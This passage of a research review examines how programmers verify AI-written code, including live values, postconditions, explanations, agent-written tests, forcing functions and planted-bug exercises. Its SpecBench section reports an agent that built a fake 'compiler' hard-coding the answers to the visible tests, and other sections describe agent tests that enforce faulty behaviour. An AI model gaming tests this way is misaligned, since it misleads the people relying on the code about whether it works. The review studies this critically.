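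The difference between the groups was not significant in either task (p = 0.206 for each). Five of the nine people without live values failed at least one task (one failed both), compared with none of the eight who had them. A test on those numbers gives p of about 0.03, but this comparison was chosen after the results were known and combines two different kinds of failure. The result is promising but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

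How people found the tie is more informative. Five of the eight with live values noticed it in the intermediate values. Only one person in the other group did, although everyone in that group could have printed the same values. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code and the other two tried only one suggestion on the supplied input.

Live values reduced effort in only one of the two tasks. On the table task, participants with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel listing the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. On the letter-pair task, the reported load did not differ significantly. The typical participant with live values took almost four minutes longer on that task, but excluding people who submitted a wrong solution removes the difference. Those people had finished early because they hadn't noticed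 there was anything to fix.

The string the researchers supplied happened to contain a tie. With a different string, the values beside the code would all have been correct and the error would have stayed hidden. Live values make it easier to see what code does with an input, but somebody still has to choose the input. LEAP also needs a complete program that can run, which is harder to provide for a change to a large system than for a short function.

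### Judging a general statement

A test case covers one input, while a postcondition applies to all of them. A correct postcondition should therefore be more useful than a correct test, provided programmers can tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones.

Kaufman and Murali gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, functions with AI-written postconditions. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds and was no higher when they were right.

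We can use the earlier formula for code that looks right to estimate how informative such a judgement is. Here a is 0.74 and b is 0.51, because participants approved 51% of the incorrect postconditions. If a model gets 80% of its postconditions right, a programmer's approval raises the chance that a postcondition is correct from 80% to only 85%. Rejections are not very informative either, since about two-thirds of the rejected postconditions would be correct.

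Participants did especially badly with the function `common`, which returns a sorted list of the distinct values that two lists share. This was the incorrect postcondition:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

This postcondition rejects some correct results, although it seems to cover the whole description (values found in both lists, in order, without repeats). `ret.count(value) == 1` only checks that a value appears once in the function's result, and does not remove repeats from the list that the assertion builds from `l1`. Given `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, a correct function returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares this with `[1, 1]` and the program stops with an error. Only 10% of participants who saw this postcondition recognised it as incorrect, whereas 92% recognised a correct one for the same function.

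But programmers don't simply approve whatever a model writes. For a function that matches parentheses, the results were reversed, with 82% recognising the incorrect postcondition and only 18% recognising the correct one. People seem to have trouble with particular statements, and whether they approve or reject them depends on what the statements look like.

Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged postconditions for five of the functions. Participants often compared each part of the postcondition with the corresponding part of the description. This works well when something is missing, and one participant immediately noticed that a postcondition left out the requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers. The method works badly for `common` because every part of the description has a counterpart in the code.

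Participants used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a problem they already suspected. Intuition was the least reliable method. Seven of the 12 judgements based at least partly on intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

This may help explain why TiCoder's participants did so much better. A question about `aa_bb_cc` gives the programmer the awkward input, so they only have to decide what the output should be, whereas someone judging a postcondition has to think of the awkward input first. The two experiments used different tasks, and TiCoder removed some of the wrong code itself, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the advantage of examples over general statements. But a tool that showed `[1, 1, 2]`, `[1, 4]` and the failed comparison next to the postcondition for `common`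 would probably have helped.

Participants were better at judging postconditions that check a type or compare the result with an exact arithmetic value than those of the form "if A, then B". In the work by Endres and colleagues, exact arithmetic comparisons also caught far more faulty programs than type checks did, so they are good candidates for a tool to show first.

The postconditions came from GPT-3.5, and a current model would make fewer mistakes and perhaps different ones. Programmers' difficulty with statements like the one for `common` depends less on which model wrote them. Neither experience nor expertise in Python predicted who would judge them correctly.

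### Does it help to explain the code?

Kaufman and Murali also tried having the model explain the postcondition in plain language, which they had expected to help. Some explanations matched the postcondition exactly, while others added a condition, left one out or did both.

Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and even those that matched exactly made no significant difference. They also took time to read, with participants spending about 115 seconds on a postcondition with an exact explanation, compared with about 94 seconds on one without an explanation.

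Explanations that left out a condition were the most harmful. Participants who saw them were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no explanation, and they were more confident (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). The difference in confidence was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not, although accuracy was significantly lower than with exact explanations. There is therefore better evidence that vague explanations create false confidence than that they make people less accurate than having no explanation.

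In the LEAP experiment, one of the participants who missed the tie had similarly chosen a suggestion partly because of its comments. According to its opening comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. In their theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

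Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are slow to solve by hand. It made no notable difference in small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in medium-sized ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did larger payments for correct answers.

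When the AI was wrong, the path in these explanations always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error. Explanations of code rarely expose errors this way. If an agent writes in its summary that the function subtracts refunds, the programmer still has to read or run the code to find out whether it does. The theory therefore fits Kaufman and Murali's results, because their explanations gave participants more to read without making the postcondition any easier to check.

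Other experiments outside programming have had mixed results. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them, although people finished faster. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Partial explanations may have helped because they leave people some of the reasoning to do.

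Explanations can help programmers understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code the AI has just generated. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in the editor. But a programmer can understand that a function adds up the approved charges and still not notice that it should also subtract refunds.

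The most direct test of whether explanations help would be to give programmers both good and bad advice about code, with and without explanations. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) recommends such a design for future work. Its own experiment compared three levels of explanation from an AI reviewer. Participants' reported trust was unrelated to how often they followed the reviewer's recommendation, which they did most often with the moderate level of explanation. The experiment did not test whether explanations at any level helped them reject bad advice.

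### Tests written by the agent

Agents can write both explanations and tests, and a list of passing tests looks much more like proof than an explanation does. How much the tests prove depends on which code they run and where their expected results came from.

Sometimes the tests never run the changed code. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. For those changes, passing the existing tests shows at most that the agent hasn't broken something else.

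New tests from the agent can fill this gap, but they may repeat the agent's mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) sorts tests into four kinds by running them on a faulty program and its corrected version. The billing function that ignores refunds can illustrate all four.

| Test | Faulty code | Correct code | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
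| Charge 40, refund 40, expect 0 | fails | passes | Reveals the fault |
| Charge 40, refund 40, expect 40 | passes | fails | Enforces the fault |
| Charge 40, expect 40 | passes | passes | Weak |
| Charge 40, expect 0 | fails | fails | Invalid |

A test that expects the code's faulty behavior is worse than no test. It passes while the fault remains, so the code seems correct. When somebody later fixes the fault, the test fails and the fix looks like a mistake.

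To find out how common such tests are, the researchers put small faults into 145 past pull requests from three large Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. They had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest did not distinguish the faulty code from the correct code. After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced the fault still did.

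This procedure explains much of the result. The model saw only the faulty code and revised each test up to six times to make it pass. The tests that revealed the fault were among those it never got to pass, and the usual test-writing tools discard such tests. A programmer using one of those tools would therefore see no tests that reveal the fault. But every change in the experiment contained a fault. Most changes in real projects presumably don't, so the share of harmful tests should be lower there.

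The problem predates current agents. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined 24 Java projects and found that the expected results in AI-written tests mostly reflected what the code did rather than what it should have done.

Agents also write many "tests" that can't fail. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix reported problems in Python projects. The agents' test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and five assertions. Printing a value can help an agent work out what is wrong, but if the value is incorrect, the file still runs without an error, and a reviewer who only looks for failures will miss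 it.

The presence of tests is weak evidence that the code is right. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the problems overall, and 75.6% of those for which it wrote a test file. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 2.4% of the problems and still solved 71.8%. When the researchers told it to write tests, it again solved 359 out of 500, with 27 newly solved problems offsetting 27 it had solved before but now failed. These results concern tests that agents write for themselves while working, so they don't show that good tests are useless to a human reviewer.

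Agents' tests can also be as good as people's by other measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of deliberately introduced faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for people's tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found that agents used strong assertions about as often as people did, although the agents' tests were more likely to give different results between runs. But measuring tests by how many introduced faults they catch assumes that the existing code is correct, so a test that enforces the missing refund could score well.

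### Passing the tests without doing the task

A programmer can avoid copied mistakes by writing the tests and giving them to the agent. But because the agent works until the tests pass, it may write code that does little more than pass them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents received a full description of each task and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in ways the description already required. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

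Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close them. The worst gap grew with program size, from 21 points in programs of under 10,000 lines to 100 in those of over 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything.

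Zhao and colleagues are too broad in calling the whole gap "reward hacking", which means that the agent pursued the measure of success instead of the goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent can build three features that each work alone and then connect them incorrectly, as human programmers often do. The false compiler is a clear case of reward hacking, but most of the gap could be ordinary failure. The distinction matters for how developers should train the models, but it matters less to a programmer who sees the tests pass and would overestimate the code either way.

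Programmers can guard against code that is fitted to the tests by hiding some tests from the agent. Because the agent can't adjust the code to fit these, their results better indicate how the code will handle inputs that nobody has tried. Once a programmer shows the agent a failed test and asks for a repair, that test no longer provides independent evidence.

### What the programmer still has to judge

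Of the tools tested with people, TiCoder has the strongest evidence that it improves programmers' judgement. The case for LEAP is plausible but rests on a few participants. Both tools show the programmer something concrete, either a particular input and its result or the steps in between. Explanations in words have less support. They might work better if they pointed to something the programmer could check quickly, such as the line that subtracts refunds or a run that shows the subtraction.

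This suggests that an agent's tests would be more useful if programmers judged the expected results themselves, as in TiCoder, instead of seeing only a list of passes. For example, a test might pass when a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 leave a balance of 40. In a list of passes, that test makes wrong code look correct. A programmer who reads the test needs to know only how refunds should work, and has a good chance of seeing that the balance should be zero, much better than someone looking for a missing subtraction in the function. However, no experiment has yet compared reading an agent's expected results with reading its code, and programmers sometimes misread output that exposes a defect.

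Somebody also has to decide what the right answer is. Even on a toy problem, half of the participants who had to supply the smallest missing number got it wrong. Models can help if they don't see the code first. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write checks for ten real bugs using only a description of what the software should do. The checks agreed more closely with the description than with the code, so they were less likely to copy the code's mistakes. But the models could not make up for what a description left out. If nobody writes down that refunds reduce the balance, tests based on the description probably won't check refunds, so they can all pass even if the code handles refunds incorrectly.

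## Do highlights, forced pauses and planted errors improve checking?

Tests and live values give programmers new evidence about their code. Other tools are meant to change how programmers use the evidence they already have. They highlight suspicious code, make programmers stop and think before accepting any code, or give them practice on planted errors.

### Highlighting uncertain code

A language model writes code one *token* (a word, a symbol or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A tool can therefore highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this highlighting helps programmers.

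An unlikely token is often not a mistake. This invented function has the same kind of bug as one in their experiment. It should write a whole number in base 7:

```python
def to_base_7(num):
    if num < 0:
        return "-" + to_base_7(-num)
    digits = "0"
    while num > 0:
        digits = str(num % 7) + digits
        num //= 7
    return digits
```

Given 10, it should return `13` (one seven and three ones), but it returns `130`, because the starting `"0"` stays on the end. A low probability can mean there were several good ways to continue. The model could have named the string `digits`, `result` or `output`, and if it gave each name a probability of 30%, whichever it chose would look uncertain, although all three are fine. It might still give a very high probability to the faulty `"0"`, since programs so often start a running value at zero.

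Programmers want to know which tokens they will need to change. To estimate this, the researchers gave faulty AI-written code to nine programmers, with six working on each task, and recorded their corrections. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. In the real base-7 task, this method highlighted only the extra `"0"`, while highlighting based on the model's own probabilities marked correct words such as `if` and `return`.

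Thirty employees of a large technology company then each did three short Python tasks, one without highlights and one with each kind. They had ten minutes per task and could run a set of tests.

| Average per task | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
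| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit. One participant said there were so many highlights that they "completely ignored" them. Participants worked significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits instead. Compared with having no highlights, they also added significantly less code and saved about 40 seconds. The time saving fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), though the ten-minute limit may have hidden part of it. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

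Their edits were also better targeted. People changed 65% of the tokens marked as likely to need editing, but only 47% of the same tokens when nothing was marked. There is no sign that they neglected the remaining tokens, since a rough calculation from the averages suggests that they changed about 13% of them with or without these highlights. However, edits don't show which tokens someone checked and left alone.

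These highlights came close to marking the actual errors, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code with the help of tests. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on large records of programmers' past edits, but it would then learn mostly about mistakes that programmers notice.

For example, deleting the `"0"` in the base-7 function fixes the result for 10, but the function then returns an empty string for 0. The real task also had one special case that the tests did not cover, and eight of the 30 participants submitted code that passed the tests but failed on that case. Three of the eight had the edit highlights, and they submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those in the other two conditions. These groups are too small to show that highlights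 made anyone stop looking too soon, but the difference is a reason to test for that effect. Highlights can also only mark code that exists, so they could not point to the missing refunds in the billing function.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online without regard to programming skill. For each pictured meal, participants had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

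One forcing function had people make their own choice before seeing the advice, then let them revise it. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

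| | Advice shown at once | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The forcing functions also did not improve results across all the questions. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 67% of those with a forcing function and 72% without one. So forcing functions may have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

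The benefit was smaller when the researchers counted both the choice of ingredient to remove and the choice of replacement. By that measure, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex to use (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore remove a step that worked.

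Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, participants in the higher-scoring half on this trait went from 8% to 29% correct in picking the ingredient with a forcing function. The other half gained almost as much, going from 9% to 26%. On both choices together, the higher group improved from 2% to 11%, while the lower group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

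The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, but delay alone may not help programmers. Agents already keep them waiting, and two of the four engineers whom Catalan and colleagues watched looked away while the agent worked. Making a choice first seems easier to carry over to code. Before opening the agent's billing function, a programmer could write down what the balance should be after a charge and an equal refund, so that an answer of 40 would be obviously wrong.

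The effect of a forcing function also depends on which question people have to answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before seeing its draft. Some had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose by users' preference alone.

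A coding plan might include the step "add up each member's approved charges". Asking what the plan assumes could lead a programmer to notice the assumption that only charges affect a balance. But Ghosh and colleagues tested writing tasks, so we don't know whether the question would expose more errors in an agent's coding plan.

### Explaining code before using it

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a stricter forcing function called the Explanation Gate. It blocks AI-written code until the programmer explains in their own words how it works. A second AI model scores the explanation from 1 to 5. If the score is below 3, the programmer gets guiding questions and another attempt.

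The experiment had 78 novices in three groups of 26. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a website where students choose courses. One group worked without AI, one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one used the same model with the gate.

The researcher then switched off the AI and put a fault into everyone's program. This simplified version shows the kind of code involved:

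```javascript
const reply = await fetch("/enroll");
if (reply.ok) { showCourse(); } else { removeCourse(); }
```

The word `await` makes the program wait for the server to answer. The faulty version doesn't wait and never removes the course:

```javascript
const reply = fetch("/enroll");
showCourse();
```

The page now shows the course even if the server has not saved it, so the course can vanish when the student reloads. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the cause.

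| | No AI | AI without the gate | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 12 tests of the website | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time (minutes) | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Fixed the later fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Both AI groups built much better websites than the group without AI, and the two AI groups' scores did not differ significantly. But people who had used AI freely were far less likely to repair the fault afterwards. The gate removed most of that disadvantage and added about 16 minutes.

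This is good evidence that the novices who used the gate were better prepared to repair this fault, but much weaker evidence that they checked code better. Participants in the repair test knew that something was wrong and what the symptom was, whereas a programmer facing a silent defect knows neither. Explaining the code did not visibly help the gate group find errors while they were building the website, when they had to notice mistakes for themselves. Their programs failed slightly more tests on average (1.3 of the 12, compared with 0.9).

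The gate also prepared people for this particular fault. Its standard question ended with "How does it handle state updates?" (*state* is the information the page keeps track of), and the planted fault was in a state update. One sample explanation used to set the scoring standard described `await` making the program wait before it updates the list of courses. A fairer test would use a fault unrelated to the gate's question.

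The gate group also spent longer with the code. By the experiment's measure, they did 36.3 minutes of active thinking, including time at the gate, compared with 18.5 minutes for the group without it. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the slowdown itself may have contributed to the result. Another group that had to study the code for the same length of time without explaining it would help separate the effect of extra time from that of explaining.

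Six people in the unrestricted group fixed the fault without a gate. They had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 for those in the group who failed. They may have learned from the explanations, or they may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

A milder way to slow people down is to make code harder to copy. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming environment for creative computing students where the AI's code has blanks to fill in and no copy button. One student said this made them read the code line by line. That is encouraging for learning, but someone can fill in every blank correctly and still miss an error in the code around it.

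### Practising on planted errors

Students get little practice at finding AI mistakes if the AI solves all their exercises. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) therefore planted bugs in correct AI-written code. They analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland.

A student described a task in words, and a model wrote the program. If the program failed the hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the model made a small change, such as counting each item twice or starting a loop one position too late. The system then gave the student the first altered version that compiled but failed the tests.

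On the first faulty program of a session, students' next response was successful for 90% of planted bugs and 51% of natural ones. The researchers counted two different kinds of response as "successful", and we can separate them using the rates they report.

| Successful response to the first faulty program | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the program until it worked | 62% | 29% |
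| Student asked again, and the model's new program was correct | 28% | 22% |
| Total | 90% | 51% |

The second row is a poor measure of students' ability to find errors. By the time the system planted a bug, the model had already solved the task from the student's description, so asking it again usually produced another correct program. The system then generally planted a new bug in that program.

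The first row does not show better vigilance either. A planted bug was a small change to a program that had just passed every test, while a natural bug often meant that the student had described the task badly. The typical edit after a planted bug changed four characters, compared with 24 after a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues say the figures are not a comparison of how difficult the two kinds of bug are.

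Students also didn't need to suspect errors themselves, because the instructions warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes and failing tests showed them when it had. The system discarded any altered program that passed the tests, so the exercise left out silent defects. It gave students useful practice in locating and repairing a known fault, but programmers who miss silent defects usually fail earlier, when they have to think of something to test.

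Many students said the exercise had helped them understand and debug code, and some said they had become more careful about checking. The study had no comparison group without planted bugs, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether the skill carries over to new tasks.

### Would the practice carry over to unannounced errors?

The closest evidence comes from two experiments in earlier sections. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after feedback on the defects they had missed, but the study had no comparison group without feedback. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Accepting a silent defect has elements of both, so it is hard to predict from Skitka's result whether practice would help.

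In a direct test, one group of programmers would practice with planted bugs and another would get the same amount of practice with ordinary AI code. Some weeks later, both groups would receive ordinary-looking work in which all the visible tests passed but some of the code had silent defects, and they would not be warned. The researchers would count the defects each group found and the correct code it rejected or needlessly changed. The second count would help show whether the training had improved checking or merely made people suspicious of everything.

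The practice would probably also have to change. The exercise discards altered programs that pass the visible tests. It could instead keep those that are still wrong and have students practise choosing tests by asking them for an input that exposes the fault. For the base-7 function without its extra `"0"`, that input is 0.

Planted errors could also measure how well programmers check code at work, as Clover's unsuitable suggestions did for students using code completion. If a team planted 40 defects in changes awaiting review and reviewers caught 16, the team could estimate that reviewers catch roughly 40% of similar defects. The planted defects would have to resemble real ones, and the team would have to make sure none reached customers.

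### When the pause becomes routine

People may stop responding to a warning or a forced pause after seeing it many times, which is called *habituation*. The experiments on forcing functions were too short to show much about this. The meal study took 15 minutes on average, and participants saw the Explanation Gate only 6.6 times each. A programmer who approves 40 changes a day would see it that many times before mid-morning.

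Even within two hours, some people gave answers that explained nothing. Participants made 412 attempts to explain code at 172 stops, so the gate rejected 240 attempts if every stop ended in a pass. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of the rejected answers only repeated the request or the names in the code. It is unclear how these were counted, because the software stored the length of each answer but not its text.

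Most people passed after a round or two of feedback. They may have understood the code better by then, or they may have learned what kind of answer the scoring model accepted. Programmers at work could also ask an AI to write the explanation for them.

Jarmak likewise warns that a forcing function might get experienced reviewers into the habit of entering meaningless text, though this is an argument, not a measured result. The suggested remedy is to ask for evidence tied to the specific change. A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a click, but to answer "Which test would fail if the code ignored refunds?" they have to find a test or admit that there isn't one. However, somebody has to think of refunds before the tool can ask about them, and a general question such as "What could go wrong here?" is easier to answer without saying anything useful.

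Too many interruptions cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding because so few alarms matter. A gate that stops every change is effectively an alarm that always sounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that five changes in 100 are defective. If every change triggers a pause, 95 of the 100 pauses will fall on changes with no defect. If the team pauses only the 20 changes that affect payments or stored data, and three of the five defective changes are among them, about one pause in seven will fall on a defective change, but the other two defective changes will never trigger a pause. The benefit depends on choosing the right 20 changes.

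It can be sensible to ignore a frequent alarm if it has rarely pointed to a real problem. The Explanation Gate took about two minutes per stop. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time, that is worthwhile if the pause gives the programmer a fair chance of finding a serious defect, but not if they type the same sentence each time. The experiment did not measure how many defects people found while explaining the code, so we can't tell whether the stops were worthwhile.

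Jarmak suggests using pauses only when a programmer is accepting code quickly because they believe they already know what it does. Someone exploring an unfamiliar problem may already be comparing and rejecting suggestions. A tool might identify these moments by a very fast approval or a series of accepted suggestions from the same agent, but programmers can also be fast because they are experts.

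Deadlines may matter too. Jarmak cites a computational pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent. The same may not hold for programmers, but a team that adds a two-minute pause without extending the deadline has to take that time from something else, possibly from checking.

### Do these results apply to coding agents?

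In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a review of research on the security of AI-assisted programming, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers have not adequately validated warnings or forcing functions in work with coding agents. They also say that warnings can lose their effect with repeated exposure and that developers who receive many approval requests may examine each one less carefully. They present these as general risks and do not say how quickly either happens.

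The experiments above support the review's main conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether forcing functions help people reject wrong advice, but the advice was about meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied programmers, but gave them short functions, all faulty, and a set of tests to run. The Explanation Gate worked inside a real code editor, but its users were novices, and the main result was about later repairs.

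The gate would also be awkward to use with an agent. It stopped any AI insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters, so an agent that edits a dozen files would trigger it repeatedly. If the gate waited until the agent had finished, the programmer would have to explain the whole change at once, and most of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed already found it hard to keep up with line-by-line review.

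Agents commonly force a pause by asking for permission to run a command or open a file. But most developers in the same survey often approved at least one type of request without close review. The survey does not show whether they had once been more careful, so it is not direct evidence of habituation. Still, a request that developers can dismiss with a single click requires less of them than the forcing functions in the meal study, which made people choose first, wait or ask for the advice.

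A proper test in everyday agent work would need thousands of changes. Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of defects and a pause raises this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a team would need about 385 defective changes with the pause and 385 without it. If 5% of changes are defective, that means about 7,700 changes in each group, and the team would still have to find out which were defective. Planting known defects would make the test much smaller, but reviewers who met errors far more often than usual would probably become more alert, so the test would overstate how many defects they catch in ordinary work.

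## Do smaller steps, project maps and AI reviewers improve checking?

A forced pause adds a step but leaves the rest of the checking unchanged. Designers have also tried changing the checking itself, by splitting the AI's work into smaller pieces, showing programmers which part of a project an agent is changing, or having a second AI look for mistakes.

### How much work the checking takes

*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people working on three Python tasks. It compared working without AI to using inline suggestions, a chat, or a structured mode that prompted programmers to state their request in a set format. The three AI modes used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface.

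With AI, people reported less workload, finished faster and produced more correct programs. But they also had to check and repair what the AI wrote, and the researchers measured this *verification load* with an index built from five things they could observe:

- failures
- the time before the code first compiled
- churn, meaning code that people wrote and then changed
- pauses
- switches, which interrupt the work

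Verification load depended on the interface and the task's complexity. Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. This doesn't prove checking tired people out, because the load wasn't randomly assigned, and tired people also pause more and make more mistakes.

The index is also hard to interpret as a measure of checking. In the billing task, a programmer who noticed the missing refunds would stop to think and rewrite the loop, which would produce more pauses and more churn than running the supplied example and submitting the faulty code. A lower load could therefore mean that an interface makes checking easier or that people do less of it. The correctness scores don't show which, because a finished program can be right even if the programmer caught no mistakes.

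*Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, a 2026 study, reports the opposite effect: AI assistance increased people's workload when they had to understand code, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. The researchers argue that the AI gave people a second task, because they had to manage the conversation and compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. The two results may be compatible, since an AI can take over much of the writing, but people whose task is to understand the code must still do that themselves. Reviewing an agent's finished change is probably closer to understanding code than to writing it.

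AI also affects when people check. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers without AI checked their work often and briefly. Those with AI got through the earlier stages faster and had more time for checking and debugging at the end. Of the 16 participants who let the AI write the implementation, 11 spent the final stage reading the code to judge its quality and see whether it followed their intended approach. By then there is more code to read, and an early mistake may already have affected all the code after it.

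### Splitting the work into steps

Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested whether people check better when they can inspect the work in parts. They built three tools on the same family of models. The first was an ordinary chat that listed its assumptions, then wrote and ran code for the whole task. The second, Phasewise, showed its assumptions about each column of data, then a plan, then the code. The third, Stepwise, divided the task into small goals and showed the assumptions, code and results for each before moving on. People could edit the assumptions and code in both Phasewise and Stepwise.

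One task was to find the five most highly rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and did not clean up the ratings column. In code, the first mistake might appear as a comparison such as `brand == "Nivea"`, which looks fine. The same assumption is easier to question when it is written out as "all Nivea products have the brand name Nivea".

Eighteen people experienced in data analysis did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen tasks that the AI got wrong in all ten trial runs, and they told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. Whenever a participant declared a task finished while a problem remained, the researcher pointed it out.

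| 36 tasks with each tool | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the researcher had to point out a missed problem | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on completed tasks (minutes) | 9 | 11 | 10 |

This experiment did measure missed errors, and they fell as the work was divided into smaller steps. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.61), and an experiment this small could easily fail to detect a worthwhile improvement. If the true rates were 13 in 36 and 8 in 36, an experiment would need about 165 independent tasks with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

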